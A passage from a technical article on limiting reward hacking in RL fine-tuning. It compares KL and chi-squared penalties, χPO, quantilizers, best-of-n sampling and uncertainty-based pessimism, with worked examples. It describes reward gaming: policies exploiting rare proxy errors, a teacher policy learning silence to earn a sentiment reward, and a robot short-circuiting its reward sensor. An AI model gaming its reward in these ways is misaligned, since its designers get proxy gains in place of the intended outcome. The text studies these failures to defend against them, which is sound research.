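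Actions A, B, C and D have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5. D's true reward is −2, and the base policy's true return is 0.76.

| Weight $b$ | Probability of D | KL divergence | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.004 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.05 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 7.2% | 0.15 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 33.9% | 1.11 | 2.59 | 0.21 |

The true return peaks at 0.87 near $b = 2.5$ and drops below the base policy's when $b$ is less than about 1.5. The proxy return and the divergence both keep rising as $b$ shrinks, so neither shows where the peak is.

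### An adversary who changes the rewards

The penalty also solves a game. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and subtracts an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the proxy reward of each action. Setting $f = \Delta/b$ in the identity and dropping its last term gives the Donsker-Varadhan inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] \le b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + b \ln \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\Delta/b}\big].$$

If the adversary can use any $\Delta$ for which $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\Delta/b}] \le 1$, the last term is at most zero, so the adversary can lower the return by at most $b$ times the KL divergence. Choosing $\Delta = b \ln \rho$, where $\rho$ is the density ratio, lowers it by exactly that amount. The penalised objective is therefore the worst-case return over this set of rewards, and the policy that maximises it is the maximin policy.

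The condition allows large cuts only on rare actions. An action with base probability $p$ can lose at most $b\ln(1/p)$, which at $b = 3$ is 13.8 for D, 5.0 for C and 2.7 for A or B. The adversary must also offset cuts with increases elsewhere, because the condition implies that the average of $\Delta$ under the base policy is zero or less. Given D's actual error of 7, the true reward lies in the set at $b = 3$ only if the other true rewards are about 0.3 above their proxy scores. At $b = 1$, D can lose at most 4.6, so the true reward lies outside the set whatever the other rewards are.

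*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) analyses this game for problems with many steps. The adversary incurs a penalty of $b\,(\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\Delta/b}] - 1)$ in each state, averaged over the states that the policy visits. If this penalty is zero or less in every state, the policy earns at least its KL-penalised value under the changed reward.

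*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) covers any convex penalty and proves that the penalised policy is optimal under the worst-case reward. The useful part of this result is the guaranteed return, because optimality under the worst-case reward tells us little about a policy. In the single decision above, that reward is the same for every action, 0.97 at $b = 3$, so every policy is optimal under it. The paper's formula for entropy penalties, which are KL penalties towards the uniform policy, implies the same tie between actions in each state of a longer problem.

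*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman et al., 2021) derives the penalty from the uncertainty set. The right penalty for a given policy is the largest loss of return that the set allows, which is the set's support function. In a single decision where every reward may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, that loss is $\epsilon$ for every policy, so the penalty doesn't change how policies rank. A KL penalty is right if the developer believes the exponential condition.

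### The guarantee for light-tailed errors

Real errors needn't satisfy that condition. With $e = \tilde R - R$ in place of $\Delta$, the inequality becomes

$$J_R(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - b\ln \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{e/b}\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised objective also maximises this lower bound on the true return. The developer has to supply an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{e/b}]$, and a finite one exists only if the overestimates are light-tailed.

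In the four-action example, the guaranteed return is 0.77 at $b = 10$, 0.70 at $b = 3$, 0.50 at $b = 2$ and −1.01 at $b = 1$. Only the guarantee at $b = 10$ exceeds the base policy's return of 0.76. The penalty that gives the best guarantee is about four times as strong as the one that gives the best actual return.

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed under the base policy, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the exponent that gives the tightest bound limits the proxy's overestimate to $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about $4.5\sigma$ at 10 nats.

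A developer can easily get a false bound, because the exponential average depends mostly on the rarest and largest errors. A developer who checked 100 actions drawn from the base policy would see no D 37% of the time and might conclude that the proxy had no error. The calculated guarantee at $b = 1$ would then be 1.48, while the true return is 0.21.

The guarantee limits how bad the result can be but doesn't promise an improvement. Kwa and colleagues do prove such a promise, under the further assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. The factor $e^{\tilde R/b}$ then splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so weakening the penalty keeps raising the true return, without limit if the true reward has none. (They state the theorem for all light tails, but it needs tails thinner than any exponential. Otherwise the penalised objective may have no maximum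 when $b$ is small.)

Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters a great deal. In their counterexample, the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except where the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Strong optimisation selects these noisy outputs, whose true reward is mediocre. If only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold are kept, the average true reward falls to 0 as the threshold rises. If a KL penalty is used instead, the average approaches 1 as the penalty weakens, whereas with no error it would grow without limit.

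### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The average $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{e/b}]$ is then infinite for every $b$, so the guarantee fails no matter how strong the penalty is.

Kwa and colleagues show that this is a real failure and not a weakness of the proof. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have a proxy return as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative proportions. This raises the proxy return by roughly $c$ or more. If $p_t$ is the base policy's probability of exceeding $t$, the cost is about

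$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{t\,p_t}.$$

With an exponential tail, $\ln(1/p_t)$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the required KL divergence approaches a positive limit as the threshold rises. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the required KL divergence approaches zero.

For instance, let the chance of a score above $t$ be $1/t^3$, and take $c = 10$. Giving 1% of the probability to scores above 1,000 results in a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving 0.001% to scores above a million results in only 0.0003 nats, though either choice contributes at least 10 to the expected score. The chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 in the first case to about 100 million in the second.

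A single output can have the same effect. Suppose the base policy produces it once in a million answers, and its proxy score is one million while other scores are near zero. Raising its probability to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence but increases the proxy return by about 10,000. A KL penalty would need a weight of about 120,000 to offset that gain. The same change has a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so a chi-squared penalty would need a weight of only about 100.

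If the true reward is light-tailed, the true return approaches the base policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero, even while the proxy return grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Ordinary training might increase both the true reward and the error, and they think the divergence is more likely to grow than to shrink to zero.

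A bounded reward model removes the problem in its strict form but can introduce another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would teach it to ignore very large gains and losses.

### Evidence on tails and on current practice

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model. The larger model's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average score by less than 0.03.

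These results suggest light tails, but they measure the tails of the score, not of the error. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, and a budget of 10 nats can make much rarer outputs common. Both models are small by current standards.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimising with a KL penalty will improve true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found in experiments that true reward declined under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on true quality, because high-error answers tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that KL regularisation alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

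In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all cutting-edge language models were trained with KL regularisation towards a predictive base policy. Research in 2026 is more mixed. Liu and colleagues' survey describes the penalty as a common part of RLHF, but Wang and colleagues trained without it.

Without the penalty, PPO and similar algorithms still limit each update, but only relative to the previous policy, so many small updates can add up to a large drift from the base policy. A survey and an academic experiment also don't show what laboratories do with their commercial models.

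### Chi-squared preference optimisation

If the proxy's root mean squared error under the base policy is $\epsilon$, it overestimates a policy's return by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. A penalty of $b(1+\chi^2)$ grows faster than this as the policy moves away, and the overestimate can exceed the penalty by at most $\epsilon^2/(4b)$. Therefore

$$J_R(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - b\,(1+\chi^2) - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4b}.$$

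This inequality requires the mean squared error to be finite, but it doesn't require an exponential tail. In the example of the one-in-a-million output, the root mean squared error is 1,000, so the inequality allows an overestimate of up to 10,050, close to the actual 10,000.

The two penalties also spread probability differently. A KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of C and D by factors proportional to $e^{2/b}$ and $e^{5/b}$ respectively, so favouring C strongly means favouring D far more. A chi-squared penalty makes each density ratio proportional to the amount by which the proxy score exceeds a threshold. In the four-action example, the true return peaks at 0.87 under the KL penalty and at 1.30 under the chi-squared penalty, where C has 83% of the probability and D has 17%. A developer would still have to choose $b$ without being able to see where the true return peaks.

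*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds the chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a policy $\pi$ is optimal under the KL penalty, the reward must equal $b\ln\rho$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

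Their method, χPO, replaces $\ln\rho$ with $\rho + \ln\rho$, which corresponds to combining a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty, and clips extreme values. It keeps the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to zero, and the answer's reward can't be recovered from a probability of zero. If rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the density ratio under the optimal policy is at most about $1 + R_{\max}/b$, compared with about $e^{R_{\max}/b}$ under a KL penalty alone. When $R_{\max}/b$ is 10, these bounds are about 11 and 22,000.

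Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ comparisons of answers from the base policy and a suitable $b$, the regret against any chosen policy $\pi^*$ is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}{n}}.$$

The guarantee depends only on the coverage of $\pi^*$. For the policy that always takes C, $1+\chi^2$ is 5.3. It would be 100 for the policy that always takes D, but this does not weaken the guarantee. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

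The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the language model can represent the optimal penalised policy. The bound contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, about 22,000 for a reward range of 5, so it shows how regret scales but gives no usable number. The best $b$ depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$, and choosing $b$ without knowing this coverage gives a weaker bound. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind if people's preferences don't follow from any single reward.

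They illustrate the difference with their own example, a choice among four answers. The base policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time and gives each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0. A dataset of $n$ comparisons may well contain neither, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. If it does, at $n = 100$ and $b = 0.1$, the KL solution gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.20. The χPO solution gives it 3% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.47. A larger $b$ raises the KL solution's expected true reward to 0.42, so this example doesn't show that DPO fails for every $b$. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to support that claim.

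They also trained a model with one billion parameters to summarise posts and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline's.

| Weight $b$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO degrades far less when training runs long or the penalty is weak. Equal weights don't mean equal restraint, though, because χPO adds a second penalty at the same $b$. With the best setting for each method, the difference is within the noise. The experiment supports χPO as protection against a badly chosen setting more than as a way to get better summaries.

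### When the base policy is only an imitation

The guarantees so far are for safety relative to the base policy, but a language model's base policy is a learned imitation of people. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to the imitation doesn't ensure staying close to the people. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. Training reduces the divergence of the people from the imitator, which is only 0.01 in this case. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

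They show how a capable optimiser could use this gap if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor mixes all computable hypotheses about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every hypothesis, the mixture contains a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and behaviour that maximises the proxy reward from then on. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about one-millionth of the original's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises the proxy therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over its whole lifetime.

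More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They don't attribute the problem to KL divergence itself. Limiting total variation distance, the sum of absolute changes in probability, would be worse even with a perfect imitator, because the optimiser would use the whole limit to make the highest-scoring actions more likely, however rare they were to begin with.

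To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a policy on top of the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The training method limited the KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The policy used most of its budget at the start, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

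A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even that share of real conversations. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns reward.

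Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. If the correct hypothesis is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators. The imitator then gives probability zero to any action the demonstrators would never take, so no policy with finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action.

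These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Requests become rarer over time, but no one yet has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

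## Quantilizers and best-of-n: limiting how far selection can go

A KL penalty can let a policy make a very rare answer thousands of times more common. A quantilizer limits the density ratio, which is how many times more common any answer can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximiser might find a profitable strategy that no human trader would try, whereas a quantilizer picks at random among the more profitable strategies that human traders might plausibly use.

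### The density-ratio guarantee

A $q$-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions from highest to lowest proxy reward and selects from the top until their base probabilities add up to $q$. If the last action would take the total past $q$, only the part of its probability that fits counts. The quantilizer then samples from the selected actions in proportion to their counted base probabilities. Each selected action's probability is therefore its counted base probability divided by $q$, and every other action's probability is zero.

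The guarantee follows in two lines. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost. Then

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[c]}{q}.$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the base policy's expected cost, whatever the cost is. For a learned reward, the relevant cost is the amount by which the proxy overestimates the true reward, counted as zero where it doesn't. If this averages at most $\epsilon$ under the base policy, then

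$$J_R(\pi_q) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\tilde R] - \frac{\epsilon}{q}.$$

This requires no assumption about the tails of the error except that its average is finite. A KL penalty barely restrained the one-in-a-million output with a proxy score of one million. If that output's true reward is near zero, it adds about 1 to the mean overestimate, so a 0.01-quantilizer can lose at most about 100 to it.

### Choosing q in the four-action example

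The actions, ranked by proxy score, are D, C, B and A, with base probabilities of 0.01, 0.19, 0.40 and 0.40. The mean overestimate is 0.07, all of it from D.

| $q$ | Policy | Proxy return | Error at most | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base policy | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 67% B, 32% C, the rest D | 1.38 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 95% C, 5% D | 2.15 | 0.35 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 90% C, 10% D | 2.30 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
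| 0.02 | 50% C, 50% D | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Always D | 5.00 | 7.00 | −2.00 |

The guaranteed return equals the true return in every row, because all of the error is in D and D's probability is always multiplied by the full factor of $1/q$. The guarantee is highest at $q = 0.2$. It equals $2 - 0.04/q$ between 0.01 and 0.2, which rises with $q$, and $1 + 0.16/q$ between 0.2 and 0.6, which falls as $q$ increases.

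Widening the selection raises the guarantee as long as the next action's proxy score is higher than the return guaranteed so far. At $q = 0.2$ the guarantee is 1.80 and the next action, B, scores 1, so the developer should stop widening the selection there.

A false bound is harmful mainly when it is used to choose $q$. A developer who wrongly believed that the mean overestimate was 0.01 would set $q = 0.01$ and again end up with D. If the developer had fixed $q$ at 0.2 beforehand, the supposed guarantee would have been 2.10, but the policy would still have earned 1.80.

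### Why no other policy guarantees more

Suppose the developer knows the mean overestimate $\epsilon$ under the base policy but not which actions it falls on. For any policy, the worst case puts the whole overestimate on the action whose probability the policy raises by the largest factor, $K$, and the policy's expected overestimate is then $K\epsilon$. This depends only on $K$, so the developer should look for the policy with the highest proxy return at each value of $K$. That policy raises actions to $K$ times their base probability, starting with the top-scoring one, until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer with $q = 1/K$. The best quantilizer is therefore a maximin policy, which is why $q = 0.2$ gives the same policy as the maximin rule did earlier under this bound.

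If a policy takes an action that the base policy never takes, the possible loss has no limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this affects some methods that look cautious, such as choosing the single action that maximises a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human demonstrations. If actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the base policy takes each exact action with probability zero, so any single choice can be arbitrarily bad.

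The argument assumes a bound on overestimates alone. Carey considers a bound on the net average error, where underestimates of some actions can offset overestimates of others. Under that bound, if the proxy underestimates no action by more than $u$, the guarantee falls by a further $u(1-q)/q$. In the four-action example, allowing underestimates of up to 1 lowers the guarantee at $q = 0.2$ from 1.80 to −2.20.

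Carey proves that a quantilizer can be the wrong choice. Suppose no overestimate exceeds $M$ but underestimates have no limit. The proxy could overvalue every action by $M$ except one low-ranked action, which it undervalues so much that the base policy's average error looks small. A quantilizer that never takes the low-ranked action loses the full $M$, as a maximiser does, but has a lower proxy return. Under these assumptions, the best guarantee comes from either full maximisation or the base policy. If errors have no limit in either direction, only the base policy has any guarantee.

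### Sequences of decisions

In a problem with many steps, capping the density ratio of each action separately may not be enough, because the ratios multiply along a trajectory. Suppose a disaster requires an unusual action at each of ten steps, and the base policy takes it one time in ten at each step, so it causes the disaster once in ten billion runs. If the proxy ranks the unusual action highest every time, a policy that samples from the top tenth at every step causes the disaster in every run. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the known weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers. The stepwise cap is adequate if the decisions don't affect one another and the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision, since the expected harm from each grows at most tenfold.

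Ranking whole trajectories and sampling from the top tenth makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely, however long it is, because the factor of ten applies once rather than at every step. But the policy has much less room to improve. If it spread its changes evenly over 100 steps, it could raise the probability of each chosen action by only about 2.3%. When the proxy rewards at the 100 steps are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, sampling from the top tenth at every step gains ten times as much proxy return as sampling from the top tenth of whole trajectories.

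If the error in the return is a sum of errors at individual state-action pairs, the developer can instead cap the density ratio of the occupancy measure, so that the policy visits no pair more than $1/q$ times as often as the base policy does. The guarantee then has the same form as for a single decision. Finding the policy with the highest proxy return is again a linear program, because the cap is linear in the occupancy measure, but the solution usually isn't a top fraction, because the environment restricts which occupancy measures are possible. The cap covers harm from a combination of steps only if the state records the earlier steps.

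### Rewards that are corrupt in a few states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, apply quantilization to observed rewards that are correct in most states and arbitrarily wrong in a few. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They do not assume that the error is small everywhere, because all their examples violate that assumption. They also prove that some assumption is necessary, because if any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

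Their bound is on the number of corrupt states, at most $m$ out of $|S|$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly among the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a share $\delta$ of states have a true reward below $\delta$. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most $m/((1-\delta)|S|)$, and the average true reward per step is at least

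$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/|S|}$, which limits the regret per step to $1 - (1 - \sqrt{m/|S|})^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968, the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most 3.2%, and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have regret close to 1. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can also have regret close to 1, because it may have no way to learn which states are corrupt.

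This is the density-ratio argument again, with the uniform distribution over states as the base. It fails if the agent randomises over actions instead of states. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and many others lead to a single corrupt state whose observed reward is 1 and true reward is 0. Softmax, a standard method that makes higher-valued actions more probable, almost always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer over states picks each state half the time.

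Sampling among high-scoring policies has a similar weakness, since many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a general version that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. This version must estimate the value of every stationary policy, so they offer it for theoretical purposes only. The simple version is also unrealistic, because it assumes the agent can stay in any state.

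### Tests on three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on tasks with deliberately poor proxies. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In a version of Mountain Car, where a car should reach a finish line quickly, the proxy rewarded displacement to the right. In Hopper, where a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true objective subtracted a penalty for doing this.

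In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper was substantially better, and the quantilizers in the other two tasks did somewhat worse. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in two of the three it outperformed only the maximisers.

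The ranking also doesn't follow the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks in which the proxy never underestimates the true reward, so the guarantee applies only there. One difficulty may have been the small amount of data, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

### What the cap leaves open

The guarantee limits expected harm to a multiple of the base policy's, so it is weak if the base policy sometimes causes disasters. If the base policy causes a disaster in one of every 10,000 actions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause as many as one in every 100. As with KL penalties, if the base policy is a learned imitation of people, the cap limits only how far the quantilizer departs from the imitation, which may itself differ from how people act.

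The cap applies equally to good and bad rare actions. If the base policy finds an excellent solution once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000, even if the proxy correctly ranks it first. MIRI accepts this tradeoff, since avoiding unconventional strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks. It also mentions a variant that limits the system's impact only within a chosen domain.

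Satisficing, an older proposal, accepts any action whose expected score passes a threshold. The usual objection is that an agent could easily pass the threshold by building a powerful maximiser and delegating the task to it. A quantilizer may still do this, but at most $1/q$ times as often as the base policy.

In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems calls training a quantilizer an open problem. For single answers from a language model, however, sampling is enough. The developer draws $m$ answers from the base policy, ranks them by proxy reward and returns one of the top $k$ at random. An answer $a$ appears $m\pi_0(a)$ times on average, and each copy is returned with probability at most $1/k$, so no answer becomes more than $m/k$ times as likely as under the base policy. The developer doesn't need to know any of the base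 probabilities.

### Best-of-n sampling

With $k = 1$, this procedure is best-of-n sampling, a common way to use a reward model without further training. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The density ratio is at most $n$, so a mean overestimate of $\epsilon$ under the base policy becomes at most $n\epsilon$.

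Best-of-5 therefore has the same cap as a 0.2-quantilizer, but its true return in the four-action example is lower, at 1.47 compared with 1.80. This is because five draws contain neither C nor D 33% of the time, and best-of-5 then has to return A or B. As $n$ increases, the true return rises to a peak of 1.52 at $n = 8$, then declines as D turns up more often. From $n = 37$ it is below the base policy's 0.76.

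If the developer knows the proxy's root mean squared error instead, the chi-squared divergence gives a bound that grows more slowly. For best-of-n, $1 + \chi^2$ is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$ for large $n$. A root mean squared error of $\epsilon$ can then inflate the expected score by at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{n/2}$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the regret of best-of-n exceeds about $0.17\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so growth of this order can occur. A developer who knows only the average error therefore can't assume that drawing more samples is harmless.

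In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the same rise and fall with several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They cite earlier reports of it, including one by Khalaf and colleagues (2025).

### Making the selection more cautious

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a remedy called inference-time pessimism, which chooses among the samples according to a chi-squared penalty. Rejection sampling can approximate the penalised policy by drawing answers from the base policy and accepting each with a probability proportional to its density ratio between the penalised and base policies. The strength of the penalty fixes the target policy, so drawing more samples brings the output closer to that target without pushing the policy further from the base.

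Yu and colleagues say this method has strong theoretical guarantees and report that its performance doesn't decline as $n$ grows. They also consider it too conservative, because it rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. They attribute this to the method penalising all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. (Block is an author of both papers.) Jinnai and others instead limit a Wasserstein distance between answers, but the computation this requires grows with the square of $n$.

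Yu and colleagues instead lower the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The predictor should be accurate on answers like those it trained on and inaccurate on others, so its squared error $\alpha$ measures unfamiliarity. Training it requires only prompts and the language model's own answers, not human labels. The method, which they call caution, returns the sampled answer with the highest value of $\tilde R - \lambda\alpha$. Since this is still one of $n$ samples, the density ratio remains at most $n$ and the bound of $n\epsilon$ still applies. The method can improve on that bound only if $\alpha$ is large where the reward model overestimates.

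They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, and counted an answer as good if it was correct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The other two tests were harder, and one, BigBench-Hard, isn't mathematical. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, then the accuracy at $n = 512$, in per cent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
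|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

Caution clearly reduces the decline on GSM8K. The headline gain of 15.5% is less informative because it is a relative figure that compares peak accuracy with caution to the reward model's accuracy at 512 samples. When both use 512 samples, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. The paper also says that accuracy with caution rises steadily with $n$, but in the table it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

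On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model becomes unreliable on problems much harder than its training data, and then gives high scores to answers that only look well reasoned. In their examples, a long, incorrect answer fell from first of 1,000 under the reward model to 996th with caution, and a short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. The incorrect answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so some of the gain may come from preferring answers in the expected format, which would matter less where format isn't part of the task.

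A predictor that matches the reward model's activations too closely is worse at detecting unfamiliar answers. Larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones, but their final accuracies were 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones, apparently because the larger predictors also reproduced the activations for unfamiliar answers. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network, as in an older technique for encouraging exploration, gave a final accuracy of at most 74.9%.

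The theoretical support is narrower than the experimental support. For linear rewards, and under assumptions that Yu and colleagues call somewhat strong, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, and the gap in value between the answer it selects and the best sampled answer becomes negligible relative to the best answer's value.

The developer also has to choose the weight on caution, from 0 (only the reward model) to 1 (only caution). On GSM8K, final accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. On BigBench-Hard, caution alone scored 11 points higher than the combination at $n = 512$, but Yu and colleagues could see this only because they had the correct answers.

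## Lowering rewards where the model is uncertain: confidence sets and ensembles

A developer usually knows more about a learned reward's accuracy than a single error bound can express. In the four-action example, the proxy's scores for A, B and C are based on many comparisons, while its score for D is based on only one or two. Separate bounds for each action can reflect this difference. Let the width $w(a)$ be an upper bound on the proxy's error on action $a$ in either direction. The action's true reward is then at least $\tilde R(a) - w(a)$.

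| Action | Proxy reward | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 7 | −2 | 12 | −2 |

The worst case puts every action at its lower bound, so the worst-case return of a policy is

$$\min_R J_R(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\tilde R(a) - w(a)\big).$$

This is an ordinary return with a lowered reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. The same holds over many steps, with the occupancy measure in place of the action probabilities. Here the maximin policy always takes C, which is the true optimum, and guarantees 1.8. The developer needs no separate limit on the distance from the base policy, because the lowered reward already penalises moving towards an action by that action's width.

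The differences between the widths help, because a single bound of 7 would leave D on top. The widths must also be large enough. If the developer shrank all four to below about 44% of their current size, D would again have the highest lower bound.

### What pessimism costs

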